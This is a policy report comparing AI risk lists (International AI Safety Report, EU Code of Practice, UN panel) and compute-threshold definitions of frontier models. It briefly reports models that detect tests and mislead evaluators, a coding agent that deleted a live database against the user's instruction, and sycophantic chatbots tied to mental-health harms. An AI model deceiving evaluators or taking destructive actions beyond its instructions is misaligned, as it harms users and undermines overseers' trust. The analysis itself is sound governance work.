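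The o3 result surprised Bengio, the report's chair, and changed how serious several risks looked, but his note on it did not require a new category. He thought o3 was relevant to cyber and biological attacks, jobs, loss of control and energy use, among other things. The report had a section on each of the first four, and its section on the environment could cover energy use.

The same pattern recurs in the first key update, where Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, explain that the field moves too fast for a yearly publication. They chose to cover only those risks on which significant new evidence had appeared since the end of 2024. Four of their five headings correspond to sections in the January edition, and the evidence under them had changed a good deal:

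- On biological risk, one study found that language models could solve problems in virology laboratory procedures better than 94% of the experts it tested. Anthropic and OpenAI had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help people make such weapons.
- On cyberattack, an AI system in a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and fixed 61%.
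- On jobs, many workers had started to use AI, but overall employment and wages had hardly changed. One study found signs of falling employment among young workers in occupations that use AI heavily.
- On control, a few laboratory studies found models that could recognise a test and give answers that misled the people running it.

The International AI Safety Report qualifies most of these findings. Many of the biological studies lacked peer review or independent replication, for example, and the results on misleading answers came mainly from laboratories. In a treaty, the thresholds and tests under a named risk can become outdated well before the name does, so somebody would have to keep revising them even if the list of names never changed.

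The fifth heading was "AI companions", meaning systems designed to form a continuing personal relationship with the user. The January edition had no section on them. By October some services were reporting tens of millions of active users. Bengio and colleagues cite research on emotional dependence and on chatbots that reinforce harmful beliefs, and reported cases of self-harm. They also cite work suggesting that companions can reduce loneliness and depression, and they consider the risks underexplored. The 2026 edition came out four months later, and the closest match among its eight headings is the section on human autonomy.

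This is the only clear case in the report's history of a risk entering the list, and advances in dangerous capabilities don't explain it well. Companion apps can cause harm through how millions of people use an agreeable chatbot, so testing whether a model can write malicious code or deceive its developers would not reveal that harm. The case fits the complaint in *Brainrot* that researchers had neglected addiction and the loss of skills. If later additions come about in the same way, drafters should worry more about overlooking how people already use current models than about failing to predict what the next model can do.

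The November update made no comparable addition to the list of harms. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) describes it as being about technical safeguards and risk management.

### Longer lists and other ways of sorting

Other bodies have compiled lists of risks that are not limited to frontier AI. One is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), by Peter Slattery and colleagues, which divides risks into domains and subdomains. The subdomain *Overreliance and unsafe use* covers people who become emotionally dependent on a system, or who trust one in a medical emergency when they should not. Another, *Loss of human agency and autonomy*, covers people who hand over important decisions until they can no longer shape their own lives. Both would plausibly fall under the single heading that the International AI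 Safety Report introduced in 2026, but they call for different tests, because researchers can observe overreliance in individual users, while loss of agency may only become visible across a workplace or a society.

A longer list of risks is less likely to omit something, but a government still has to decide where to start. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study that aimed to rank AI risks, as defined in the MIT taxonomy, by surveying 272 international experts in successive rounds (the Delphi method). If other surveys adopt the same definitions, a broad catalogue could become as entrenched as a short one.

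Experts do not agree on one taxonomy of AI risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing number of taxonomies and "a notable lack of stable scientific consensus" about frontier AI. Some taxonomies focus on a single context, such as mental health or deepfakes. The paper examines how organisations identify and assess risks rather than starting from a fixed set.

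In November 2026 a programme of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published another classification. Its leaders were Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) groups risks by their impact:

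- misuse and crime
- the integrity of information
- critical systems, such as infrastructure and public services
- social cognition and structure, including gradual effects on employment and education
- catastrophic and existential risks, including loss of control

The authors consider the first three the most pressing now because they have already caused considerable harm. They think the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood and should be assessed in advance. They also accept that one incident often belongs in several groups.

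The International AI Safety Report sorts risks largely by their source, so it separates a malicious user from a malfunctioning system. Whether risks are sorted by source or by impact matters for cases that nobody foresaw. The World Internet Conference describes an agent on an online coding platform that deleted a company's live database in July 2025, although the user had asked it to pause changes. A regulator using the International AI Safety Report's headings would first have to decide whether this was unreliability or loss of control. A regulator sorting by impact could begin with the lost data and the disrupted business. The invented market crash would fit among the risks to critical systems, which include cascading failures in finance.

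The broader groups are also vaguer. "Social cognition and structure", for example, could include almost any slow change in society. None of the five names refers to bias, privacy, copyright or the environment.

### The UN panel's seven domains

The International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope in February 2026, partly to complement the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly set up the panel in 2025, and the panel published its first output in July 2026. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio co-chairs it with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

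The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers benefits as well as risks, so its main categories are subjects rather than hazards. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page gives seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- societal applications in science, health, education and agriculture
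- economic implications
- security, systems and environmental implications
- human rights, information and democracy
- cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Several of the risks that the International AI Safety Report left out are prominent in the panel's report. One domain has the environment in its title. Two of the panel's main findings concern the few organisations able to train frontier models and the gap between countries, and the panel warns in its summary that concentrated capabilities could enable "authoritarian capture". It also discusses how training data can favour dominant languages and perspectives, which is a form of bias. Bias and privacy have no separate headings, though both would fit the domain on human rights. No heading mentions copyright, so the division of work between the two reports leaves at least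 that subject without an obvious place.

The panel adds dangers that no edition of the International AI Safety Report has used as a heading. It says interactions among several AI agents may create new risks, and it includes child safety in a domain title. It also reports links between sycophantic systems, which reinforce what users already believe, and several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. This is a more serious account of chatbot harms than Bengio and colleagues gave nine months earlier.

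The panel's domains are too vague to use as a treaty's list of risks. They could serve as a periodic check on a shorter list if the treaty required its members to consider each domain and explain any decision to add nothing from it. The panel says its report covers only some of the most pressing opportunities and risks. It plans to publish thematic briefs on fast-moving issues before its next annual report, which is due in time for the UN's Global Dialogue in May 2027.

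### How long a copied list would have lasted

A treaty that copied the thirteen headings of May 2024 would have matched the next edition in everything but wording. A treaty that copied the January 2025 headings would have matched the report for nine months, until the update on AI companions. It would then have lacked one of the eight risks in the February 2026 edition and included six that the edition no longer covered.

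An extra category takes up developers' and regulators' time and may draw attention away from worse dangers, but a missing one is more serious because it can prevent people from acting on a new danger. By that standard, the January 2025 list aged fairly well over a year in which AI capabilities changed a great deal.

Copying the most recent edition into a treaty would have been the riskier choice, because the 2026 headings leave out six subjects that the project examined a year earlier. At least three of those, the environment, market concentration and the gap between countries, were prominent in the UN panel's report by July. Bengio's team could restore the missing subjects in its next edition, but a treaty would have to be amended.

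Two revisions are too few to calculate a reliable rate of change. Bengio chaired all three editions, so the continuity may partly reflect one team's habits. But only four of the sixteen people in the interim edition's writing group were also writers in 2026, which makes it a little more notable that seven risks kept their places throughout.

Treaty drafters using the report could start with all fourteen risks that have had a section in any full edition. They would then need a reason that applies to the treaty to remove one, such as another agreement that already deals with copyright, and its absence from the latest edition would not be enough.

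## How did the EU settle on its four named AI risks?

The summit texts are not legally binding, but the EU has attached a similar list of dangers to a binding law. Its AI Act obliges companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of those models. Under the Code of Practice that accompanies the Act, signatories must always treat four risks as systemic: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The articles of the Act that create the duty name none of the four. The European Commission's AI Office picked thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting of the Code, and their first draft listed six risks.

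### The wording of the Act

Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies and products that build on a model.

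The definition lists interests to protect rather than hazards, so a danger nobody had foreseen when the Act passed could still qualify. The first condition is the hardest to meet, because weak, cheap models cause harm too. Much of the later argument was about whether a harm can be "specific" to the strongest models if weaker ones also cause it.

Under Article 55, companies must test these models, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks and their sources, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Article 56 provides for a code of practice that fills in the details, takes account of "international approaches", and identifies the type and nature of the systemic risks.

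The hazards appear in the preamble, which courts use to interpret a law but which creates no duties. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page begins with broad effects, such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy or economic security, and the spread of illegal or false content. It then lists eight dangers to which "international approaches have so far identified the need to pay attention". Seven are the items of the Hiroshima code, in the same order, ending with the risk of a chain reaction. The other covers misuse and "unintended issues of control", a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration.

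The AI Act came into force in August 2024, so non-binding wording that governments had adopted became part of a binding regulation in about nine months. The words "so far" mark the list as provisional, but lawmakers would have to pass another law to update it.

### From six risks to four

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which the chairs published in November, told signatories to treat six risks as systemic:

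- cyber offence
- CBRN weapons
- loss of control
- the automated use of models for AI research and development
- persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale illegal discrimination

The chairs described the list as non-exhaustive and asked the public which risks they should add first. At that point they seem to have expected it to grow.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, of December 2024, shortened the list to five risks because the chairs had made automated AI research an example of "loss of human oversight". This slightly changed companies' duty to assess risks, since a company that automated its research while keeping firm control of it could now argue that it had nothing to assess under that heading.

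In March 2025 the third draft removed discrimination from the list of compulsory risks, leaving four. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* quotes the chairs' explanation that companies would have to define risk tiers, or levels of danger set in advance, only for the selected risks. Discrimination joined privacy, freedom of expression and critical infrastructure on a list of risks for which tiers were optional.

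The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, came out on 10 July 2025. It kept the four named risks but made the search for other risks compulsory again.

| Version | Risks that signatories always treat as systemic | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyber, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | Signatories "may identify" more |
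| December 2024 | Cyber, CBRN, loss of human oversight, manipulation, discrimination | Signatories must consider a list of further risks when looking for more |
| March 2025 | Cyber, CBRN, loss of control, manipulation | A longer list, with optional risk tiers |
| July 2025 | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | Signatories must look for others and assess any that meet the definition |

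As the table shows, the drafters cut the compulsory named risks from six to four, but the duty to consider other risks was stronger in July 2025 than at the start.

The chairs explained their choices most fully in the second draft. They wanted to "clearly indicate" the risks that companies should start from, while leaving room for others as they became "more defined and actionable". They also published the considerations behind the selection, some of which came from Article 3(65) and some of which concerned how a harm unfolds, such as whether it is fast or irreversible. Three were practical: major international frameworks must already recognise the risk, model developers must be able to assess it, and someone must already have shown that it can be assessed.

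Each practical consideration is reasonable for a company that has to comply within months, but together they make it hard to add a new risk to the list. A risk must already be recognised in earlier lists. The chairs' examples included the Hiroshima code and the interim International Scientific Report, which was chaired by Yoshua Bengio, himself one of the Code's chairs. The third consideration favours harms that researchers already know how to measure, which comes close to writing the streetlight effect into the rules. The final Code dropped the three practical considerations from its general tests, though it still gives "international approaches" as a ground for the four risks.

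Discrimination was probably dropped from the list because of the first condition in Article 3(65), that a risk be specific to the most advanced models. A small, old model can also reject job applicants unfairly. A lack of international recognition can't explain the omission, since Recital 110 includes "harmful bias and discrimination" in the same sentence as CBRN weapons and cyberattack, and the interim scientific report had a section on bias.

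The four risks that remained match the four examples in *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper whose lead author, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair of the Code. This doesn't show that he carried the list over, since he worked on governance measures and a different group handled risk assessment. The drafters also received 427 submissions to their opening consultation, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Still, experts from the field that first wrote the list were likely to settle on it.

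### The dispute over fundamental rights

Commenting on the first draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights group, welcomed the non-exhaustive wording but objected that the list favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over documented harm to people's rights. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models, predicted in its comments (*EU AI Act*) that effort spent on the listed categories would leave better-evidenced risks short of money and staff.

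The third draft greatly intensified the dispute. In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, civil-society groups protested that the chairs had demoted child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, and risks to fundamental rights to an appendix of voluntary measures. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) explained that the draft excluded any harm that did not come from a model's advantage over other models, because it tied the selected risks to high-impact capabilities.

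Eight people who had negotiated the AI Act also wrote to Virkkunen. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the work in the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council. They said that legislators had never intended to make the assessment of risks to rights and democracy voluntary, and that a code could not narrow a law. In their view, the chairs had confused which models face the strictest duties with which risks companies must assess. A model's capabilities or reach decide whether the strictest duties apply to it. Once those duties apply, the company must assess every serious risk the model poses to health, safety, rights or society, whether or not that risk comes from its advanced capabilities.

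Each side was partly right about the wording. The lawmakers knew what they had meant, but Article 3(65) makes the link to high-impact capabilities part of the definition of systemic risk, as well as part of the test for which models to cover, so the chairs were entitled to apply it. However, the same definition names fundamental rights, and Article 55 applies to every systemic risk. If a threat to rights meets all three conditions, a company has to assess it even if a voluntary code calls it optional. The chairs acknowledged this in the third draft's preamble, where they wrote that gaps in the Code did not absolve companies of responsibility for systemic risks.

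Supporters of a short compulsory list can argue that other companies are better placed than developers to deal with many of these harms. A developer can test whether its model gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent, and the result holds for every user. But whether the model discriminates depends on its use, such as screening loans for a bank or writing labels for a shop, and only the bank can see and change its loan decisions. The second draft reflected this reasoning by including whether a developer could meaningfully assess a risk as a consideration. It also said that a developer might sometimes be able to assess a harm but not reduce it. Even Hugging Face feared that developers would handle some well-evidenced risks badly by looking at the model without its context.

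That answer works better for loans than for abusive images, because with images the developer controls the training data and many of the safeguards. It also assumes that the bank knows what the developer found. The appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* points out that risk documentation goes only to the AI Office, so companies that build on a model can't see why its developer made its decisions. The EU later dealt with the images separately, through bans that apply from December 2026.

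Commercial pressure may also have played a part. Tech Policy Press quoted an unnamed participant at an event as saying that requirements needed to be lighter so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. One anonymous remark is weak evidence of why thirteen people chose their wording. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reports considerable tension during the negotiations over whether to concentrate on extreme risks. It describes the final four risks as largely traditional AI-safety concerns, with fundamental rights almost absent except under manipulation.

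### How Appendix 1 works

Appendix 1 of the final Code has four parts, and much of the confusion about the EU's list comes from reading only the last.

The first part, on types of risk, repeats the five interests from Article 3(65): public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then gives examples that signatories must draw on, including major accidents, economic security, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment, public mental health and concentration of power. It also includes the risks that caused the protests in March, such as abusive images.

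The second part, on the nature of a risk, lists three "essential characteristics", which repeat the three conditions in Article 3(65), and six "contributing characteristics". Two of the six are that the risk grows with a model's capabilities and that it grows with the model's reach. The other four are that the risk can materialise quickly, set off other risks, be hard to reverse, and let a few people or events do disproportionate damage. The chain reaction from the Hiroshima code is therefore treated here as a feature that makes any risk worse, not as a separate hazard.

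The third part is a non-exhaustive list of 37 possible sources of risk. It covers capabilities (such as long-term planning), propensities (such as a tendency to deceive), and circumstances (such as the number of users). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that several of these sources fit AI agents closely, including learning new tasks and colluding with other AI systems. The first draft already included collusion in November 2024, before it was a common worry in diplomatic texts.

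The fourth part, on specified risks, defines the four that every signatory must assess. CBRN risk includes accidents as well as attacks, so it is broader than in the first draft. Loss of control means that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, so help with petty online fraud would not count. Harmful manipulation means the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers.

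The fourth part justifies its list in one sentence, which cites the types, nature and sources of risk, together with "international approaches" under Article 56 and recital 110. It does not derive any of the four risks from them. The documents therefore show how voluntary lists entered EU law, but not how the four were selected. Governments adopted the Hiroshima code and the Bletchley Declaration, legislators copied their hazards into a recital, and the Code's drafters cited that recital as support for four of them. The same recital would have supported separate entries for bias, disinformation that threatens democracy, or self-copying models.

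The EU's list also depends partly on what diplomats happened to emphasise before July 2025. The Paris Call left out manipulation, so drafters repeating the exercise today would find weaker recent international support for including that risk, although the evidence about persuasion has not weakened.

### Two tracks, two burdens

Measure 2.1 of the Code turns the appendix into a two-track procedure. On one track, a signatory adds the four specified risks to its assessment without having to check whether they meet the definition.

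On the other track, the signatory lists risks that could come from its model and might be systemic, starting from the five types. It must take account of incidents and near misses, what it learns from watching the model in use, and relevant information from the AI Office or its panel of independent scientists. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and identifies the ones that are systemic.

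Risks from both tracks go through the same later stages. The company writes scenarios for how the harm could happen, tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm is, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and reassess the risk.

The four are therefore not a closed list, because signatories must also search for other risks. For a named risk such as cyber offence, a company has to assess the risk before it can conclude that it is acceptable. For a risk outside the four, the company can stop early if it decides that the risk from its own product is not systemic.

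Outsiders will rarely see companies' reasoning. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the Code's publication rules, which require companies to publish summaries of their assessments only in limited circumstances and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company could consider a new danger, reject it for a poor reason and never have to explain this to the public.

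### Emotional dependence on chatbots, step by step

Emotional dependence is a useful test. The International AI Safety Report first gave AI companions a heading in October 2025, three months after the Code came out, so the Code's drafters could not have borrowed the heading from the report. Suppose a signatory is about to release a frontier model that many companion apps will run on.

Dependence easily makes the list of possible risks that the company has to compile in the first step. Appendix 1 includes "public mental health" among its examples, and the company must also consider what has happened with similar models, which by now includes the mental health incidents that the UN panel described.

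The sources also fit reasonably well, since the model can persuade people, may tend to use that ability in harmful ways, and has many end users. None of the 37 entries describes a chatbot that is simply too agreeable, but companies may consider sources that the Code does not name.

The next step is to check the risk against the three essential characteristics. It could plausibly affect the EU market, since many people use companion services and the harm concerns public health. Its potential to spread through the value chain is clearer, because every app built on the model could inherit the same manner. The remaining requirement is that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

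On a strict reading, dependence fails this test because people became attached to weaker chatbots before this model existed, so the risk isn't specific to the frontier. On a looser reading, it passes if advanced capabilities make the harm materially worse, for example because the model remembers more about the user or judges moods better. The contributing characteristics mention risks that grow with capability, which supports the looser reading, but they do not replace the essential ones. The Code's recitals also lend the looser reading some support, since they call for interpretation in light of the Code's purpose and for precaution where the science is incomplete. A company's lawyers could defend either reading, though the strict one would cost the company less.

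The strict reading is hard to apply consistently, though. Weaker models can also help somebody write malicious code, so cyber offence might fail the same test, but the test doesn't apply to it because it is on the other track.

Dependence fits the definition of harmful manipulation in one respect, since the definition specifically mentions influence over many turns of conversation that people cannot easily detect. But a chatbot that flatters users because they rated flattering answers highly is not obviously engaged in "strategic distortion", and it is not targeting anyone. The case for calling dependence manipulation would be stronger if a company had tuned the model to keep lonely people talking.

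If dependence does pass, the company must test for it with qualified staff. The Code suggests that 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations, which seems short for a harm that develops over months. Independent evaluators must normally test the model as well. If the company searches early and can't find any with the right expertise, it may go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty. This exception is most likely to apply to the least understood risks, because new fields have few experts.

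Of the two invented cases from the start of this report, the model that makes banks sell at the same time would have a good chance of getting through the procedure, since the Code lists economic security and treats cascading harm as an aggravating feature. The small protein model would never reach the procedure, because a tool that only designs proteins is not a general-purpose model.

### Enforcement and revision

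The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them by requesting information, obtaining access to models and recalling them began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

Information requests are particularly useful for finding unlisted risks. Signatories must keep track of their key decisions about systemic risk and be able to show them to the AI Office. The Commission could therefore ask a company whether it considered emotional dependence, and why it stopped considering it. Otherwise, it would depend on what each company chose to identify in its reports.

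Companies can also comply with Article 55 without signing the Code. CSET reported in July 2025 that Meta had refused to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had expressed support. Article 55 still binds companies that do not sign, but they are not bound by the list of four named risks. CSET and *Regulating AI Agents* both say that signatories gain a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume they comply. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

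Adding a fifth named risk would not require a new law, since the AI Office can encourage updates to the Code to reflect emerging systemic risks. But the third draft's preamble recognised that signatories would have to sign such updates. A company that disliked the new risk could decline, so the voluntary Code resembles a treaty whose parties must each accept an amendment. The third draft also described the Code as a possible bridge to a harmonised European standard. If that standard includes the same four risks, the list will outlast the Code, and by then companies will have built their testing teams around it.

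### The three lists side by side

The Code and the International AI Safety Report both cover many more dangers than recent summit texts. The report's editors drop a subject when they narrow their focus, whereas the Code keeps it as an example and lets each company decide whether it counts.

| Risk | EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Summit texts, 2023–2026 | International AI Safety Report, 2024–2026 |
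|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Always assess, with nuclear and radiological | Bletchley (as "biotechnology"), Seoul, Paris Call | Every edition, without a nuclear or radiological section |
| Cyberattack | Always assess | Bletchley and Paris Call, but not Seoul's ministerial statement | Every edition |
| Loss of control | Always assess | Bletchley, Seoul, Paris Call | Every edition |
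| Manipulation | Always assess | Bletchley; at Seoul only as a way to evade oversight; not in the Paris Call | Every edition |
| Bias and discrimination | Example to consider; compulsory until March 2025 | Bletchley, but not as a frontier risk | Own section until 2025 |
| Privacy | Example to consider | Bletchley, but not as a frontier risk | Own section until 2025 |
| Environment | Example to consider | Sustainability, at Paris in 2025 | Own section until 2025 |
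| Concentration of power or markets | Example to consider | Competition, at Paris in 2025 | Own section until 2025 |
| Emotional dependence | Possible under "public mental health" | Not named | Update of October 2025; closest section in 2026 is human autonomy |
| Jobs | Not named, though "economic security" is | Paris, 2025 | Every edition |
| Copyright | Separate chapter of the Code | Not named | Own section until 2025 |

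Job loss to AI is the clearest omission from the EU's appendix, which does not list it even as an example. A signatory could still count it as a risk to "society as a whole" if it decided that the risk was specific to the most capable models.

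## How quickly do definitions of "frontier" and "general-purpose" models age?

In the EU, a company has to assess the four named risks only if its model fits a legal definition. The developer of a dangerous model that falls outside the definition has no duty to test it for cyber offence or any other risk. Some definitions describe what a model can do, some compare it with other models, and some measure the computation used to train it. Definitions based on computation are the easiest to apply, but they have aged fastest.

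### The definitions in use

The EU AI Act has a broad category, general-purpose models, and a narrower one within it, general-purpose models with systemic risk. *Article 51* defines the broad category by the range of tasks a model can perform. This definition includes no size or date, so it ages slowly. More models fit it every year because small models keep gaining abilities that once required large ones.

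Commission guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it generates text, images or video, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining frontier model*. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and may change its approach. One alternative, from *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, would measure generality directly by scoring a model in four cognitive domains, such as quantitative and logical reasoning, and combining the scores.

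Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model falls into the narrower "systemic risk" category if its capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models (Article 3(64)). A model is presumed to meet this test if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (Article 51(2)). Companies can contest that presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

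The compute thresholds were a late addition to the EU AI Act, according to the Brussels think tank CERRE (2025). Legislators had written the Act around a technology-neutral definition of AI systems, and added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. CERRE calls the thresholds a significant shift away from the neutral approach.

Some American states define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. Maldonado compares their laws in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. California's SB 53 calls a foundation model "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and applies its strictest rules to developers with revenue of at least $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, an Illinois law and a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives use the same 10^26 threshold.

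New York's original version also had a $100 million floor for the cost of compute, and it covered distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. In March 2026 the state's legislators replaced both with California's language. This made the two states' definitions more consistent, but it removed the provision on distilled models, which dealt most directly with a known weakness of counting compute. New York's change is a small, clear case of a definition spreading because another government had already adopted it.

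South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also relies on training compute but leaves the threshold to a presidential decree. The government's 2025 draft of that decree set it at 10^26 operations. China's 2023 rules on generative AI set no compute threshold. They apply to services offered to the public, so they do not cover a model that a laboratory uses only internally, whatever its size.

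The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines frontier models by comparison with other models, not by a numerical capability or compute threshold. Rijo quotes its definition of a frontier model as one that outperforms all other models "that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". A model therefore keeps its frontier status until a better one has been in wide use for a year.

| Definition | Test | Figure | How the line moves |
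|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Performs a wide range of distinct tasks | 10^23 FLOP in the guidelines, plus text, image or video output | The Commission issues new guidelines |
| EU, model with systemic risk | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or has equivalent impact | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | The Commission adopts a delegated act |
| California, frontier model | Foundation model above the figure | 10^26 operations | The law requires an annual reassessment |
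| Frontier Model Forum | Beats every model in wide use for 12 months | None | Automatically, as better models spread |

### Two ways for a number to fail

As an illustration with invented round rates, suppose the largest training run of 2023 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the largest run grows fivefold each year. Suppose also that better methods cut the compute needed for any given capability to a third each year.

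| Year | Largest training run | Multiple of the EU's 10^25 line | Compute needed for a capability that took 10^25 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 | 10^25 |
| 2024 | 10^26 | 10 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 50 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 2026 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 250 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

A model trained at the EU's compute threshold used half as much compute as the world's largest training run in 2023, but uses 1/250 as much as the largest run in 2026. Companies far from the frontier can afford to train such a model, so a category meant for exceptional models comes to include ordinary ones, a problem Schuett calls over-inclusion.

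The last column shows the opposite problem. In 2026, a developer needs only about 4% as much compute to match the abilities of a 2023 model at the threshold, far too little for the presumption to apply. A growing number of developers can therefore reproduce those abilities without coming under the rule, even if the abilities were worth regulating in 2023.

Regulators can't fix both problems by moving the threshold. Raising it excludes the ordinary models but also exempts more of the efficient ones, and lowering it does the reverse. The right direction depends on whether the rule is meant to follow the most advanced models, whatever they can do, or to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability. The EU's wording in Article 3(64) supports the first aim, which would mean raising the threshold. A treaty against AI-assisted bioweapons would presumably have the second.

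The rates also give a rough lifetime for any fixed threshold. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they become ten times bigger in about 17 months, so raising a threshold tenfold would keep up with them for less than a year and a half. A capability that first took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the hypothetical frontier run of 2025, would need less than the American threshold of 10^26 about 18 months later. It would take about three and a half years to fall below the EU's lower threshold. Raising the EU's threshold to the American figure would therefore shorten the time that the law covers a new capability.

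### Checking the rates against real models

The illustration's growth rate is at the top of the measured range. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At fourfold growth, the illustration's largest training run of 2026 would use about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, still 128 times the EU's threshold. The invented timetable also runs slightly early, since Maldonado names Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP.

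Efficiency gains are harder to estimate. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, or nearly threefold a year, with a range of five to fourteen months. Even at the slow end, the 2023 capability would need only about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026, well below the EU's line. Erben and colleagues warn that efficiency experiments at the largest scales are prohibitively expensive, so nobody knows the rate well at the scales that matter most. They also say breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, which a smooth yearly rate does not show.

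Model counts support the first half of the illustration. According to Rijo, Epoch AI knew of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, from 12 developers. The first was GPT-4 in March 2023. Erben and colleagues tried to forecast the total for three dates up to August 2026, but their uncertainty ranges ran from 25 to 2,007 models, too wide for planning staffing. Maldonado cites Epoch projections of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the 2027 projection is right, about as many models will exceed the American threshold that year as exceeded the EU's in mid-2025.

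*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes many models then close to the frontier as having taken surprisingly little compute. Its examples are DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. Both figures are at most half the EU's threshold, so the presumption would not have applied to either model. Within about two years of its adoption, the threshold no longer separated near-frontier models from the rest, though this does not mean that the models below it are dangerous.

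Errors in measuring training compute matter much less than the ageing of definitions. Developers can estimate training compute either from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, running time and average utilisation, or from the model's parameters and training data. Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates differ by a factor of two at most. Frontier training compute doubles in about half a year.

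### Compute that the number misses

Developers increasingly improve models in ways that a count of training operations measures poorly or not at all. Two models with the same count can therefore differ widely in ability, so a threshold based on that count is unreliable even if regulators update it on time.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, is the easiest to include in a compute count. California counts it towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, along with fine-tuning, and the EU's preamble also includes later training. But the number of operations doesn't show how much each one contributes to capability. Erben and colleagues describe a future in which companies stop training new base models and instead improve old ones with later training that uses little compute. Capability would then rise while total compute hardly changed, which they think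 would make compute thresholds useless for prevention. They saw no sign of this in 2025, but they also write that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier, so their judgement may soon be out of date.

Distillation makes it unclear whose compute to count. If a company spends 10^26 FLOP on a large model and then 10^23 on a small one that learns from its answers, the small model inherits much of the large one's behaviour with a thousandth of the compute. Synthetic data, meaning training examples that another model wrote, causes a similar problem. The compute behind a model trained on it includes the first model's training, the writing of the examples, and the second model's own training. A developer might keep the best of ten answers or the best of a hundred, so identical data can take very different amounts of compute to produce. Erben and colleagues would treat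 generating such data as closer to building a dataset than to training. That makes the rule workable but ignores some of the compute behind a capable small model.

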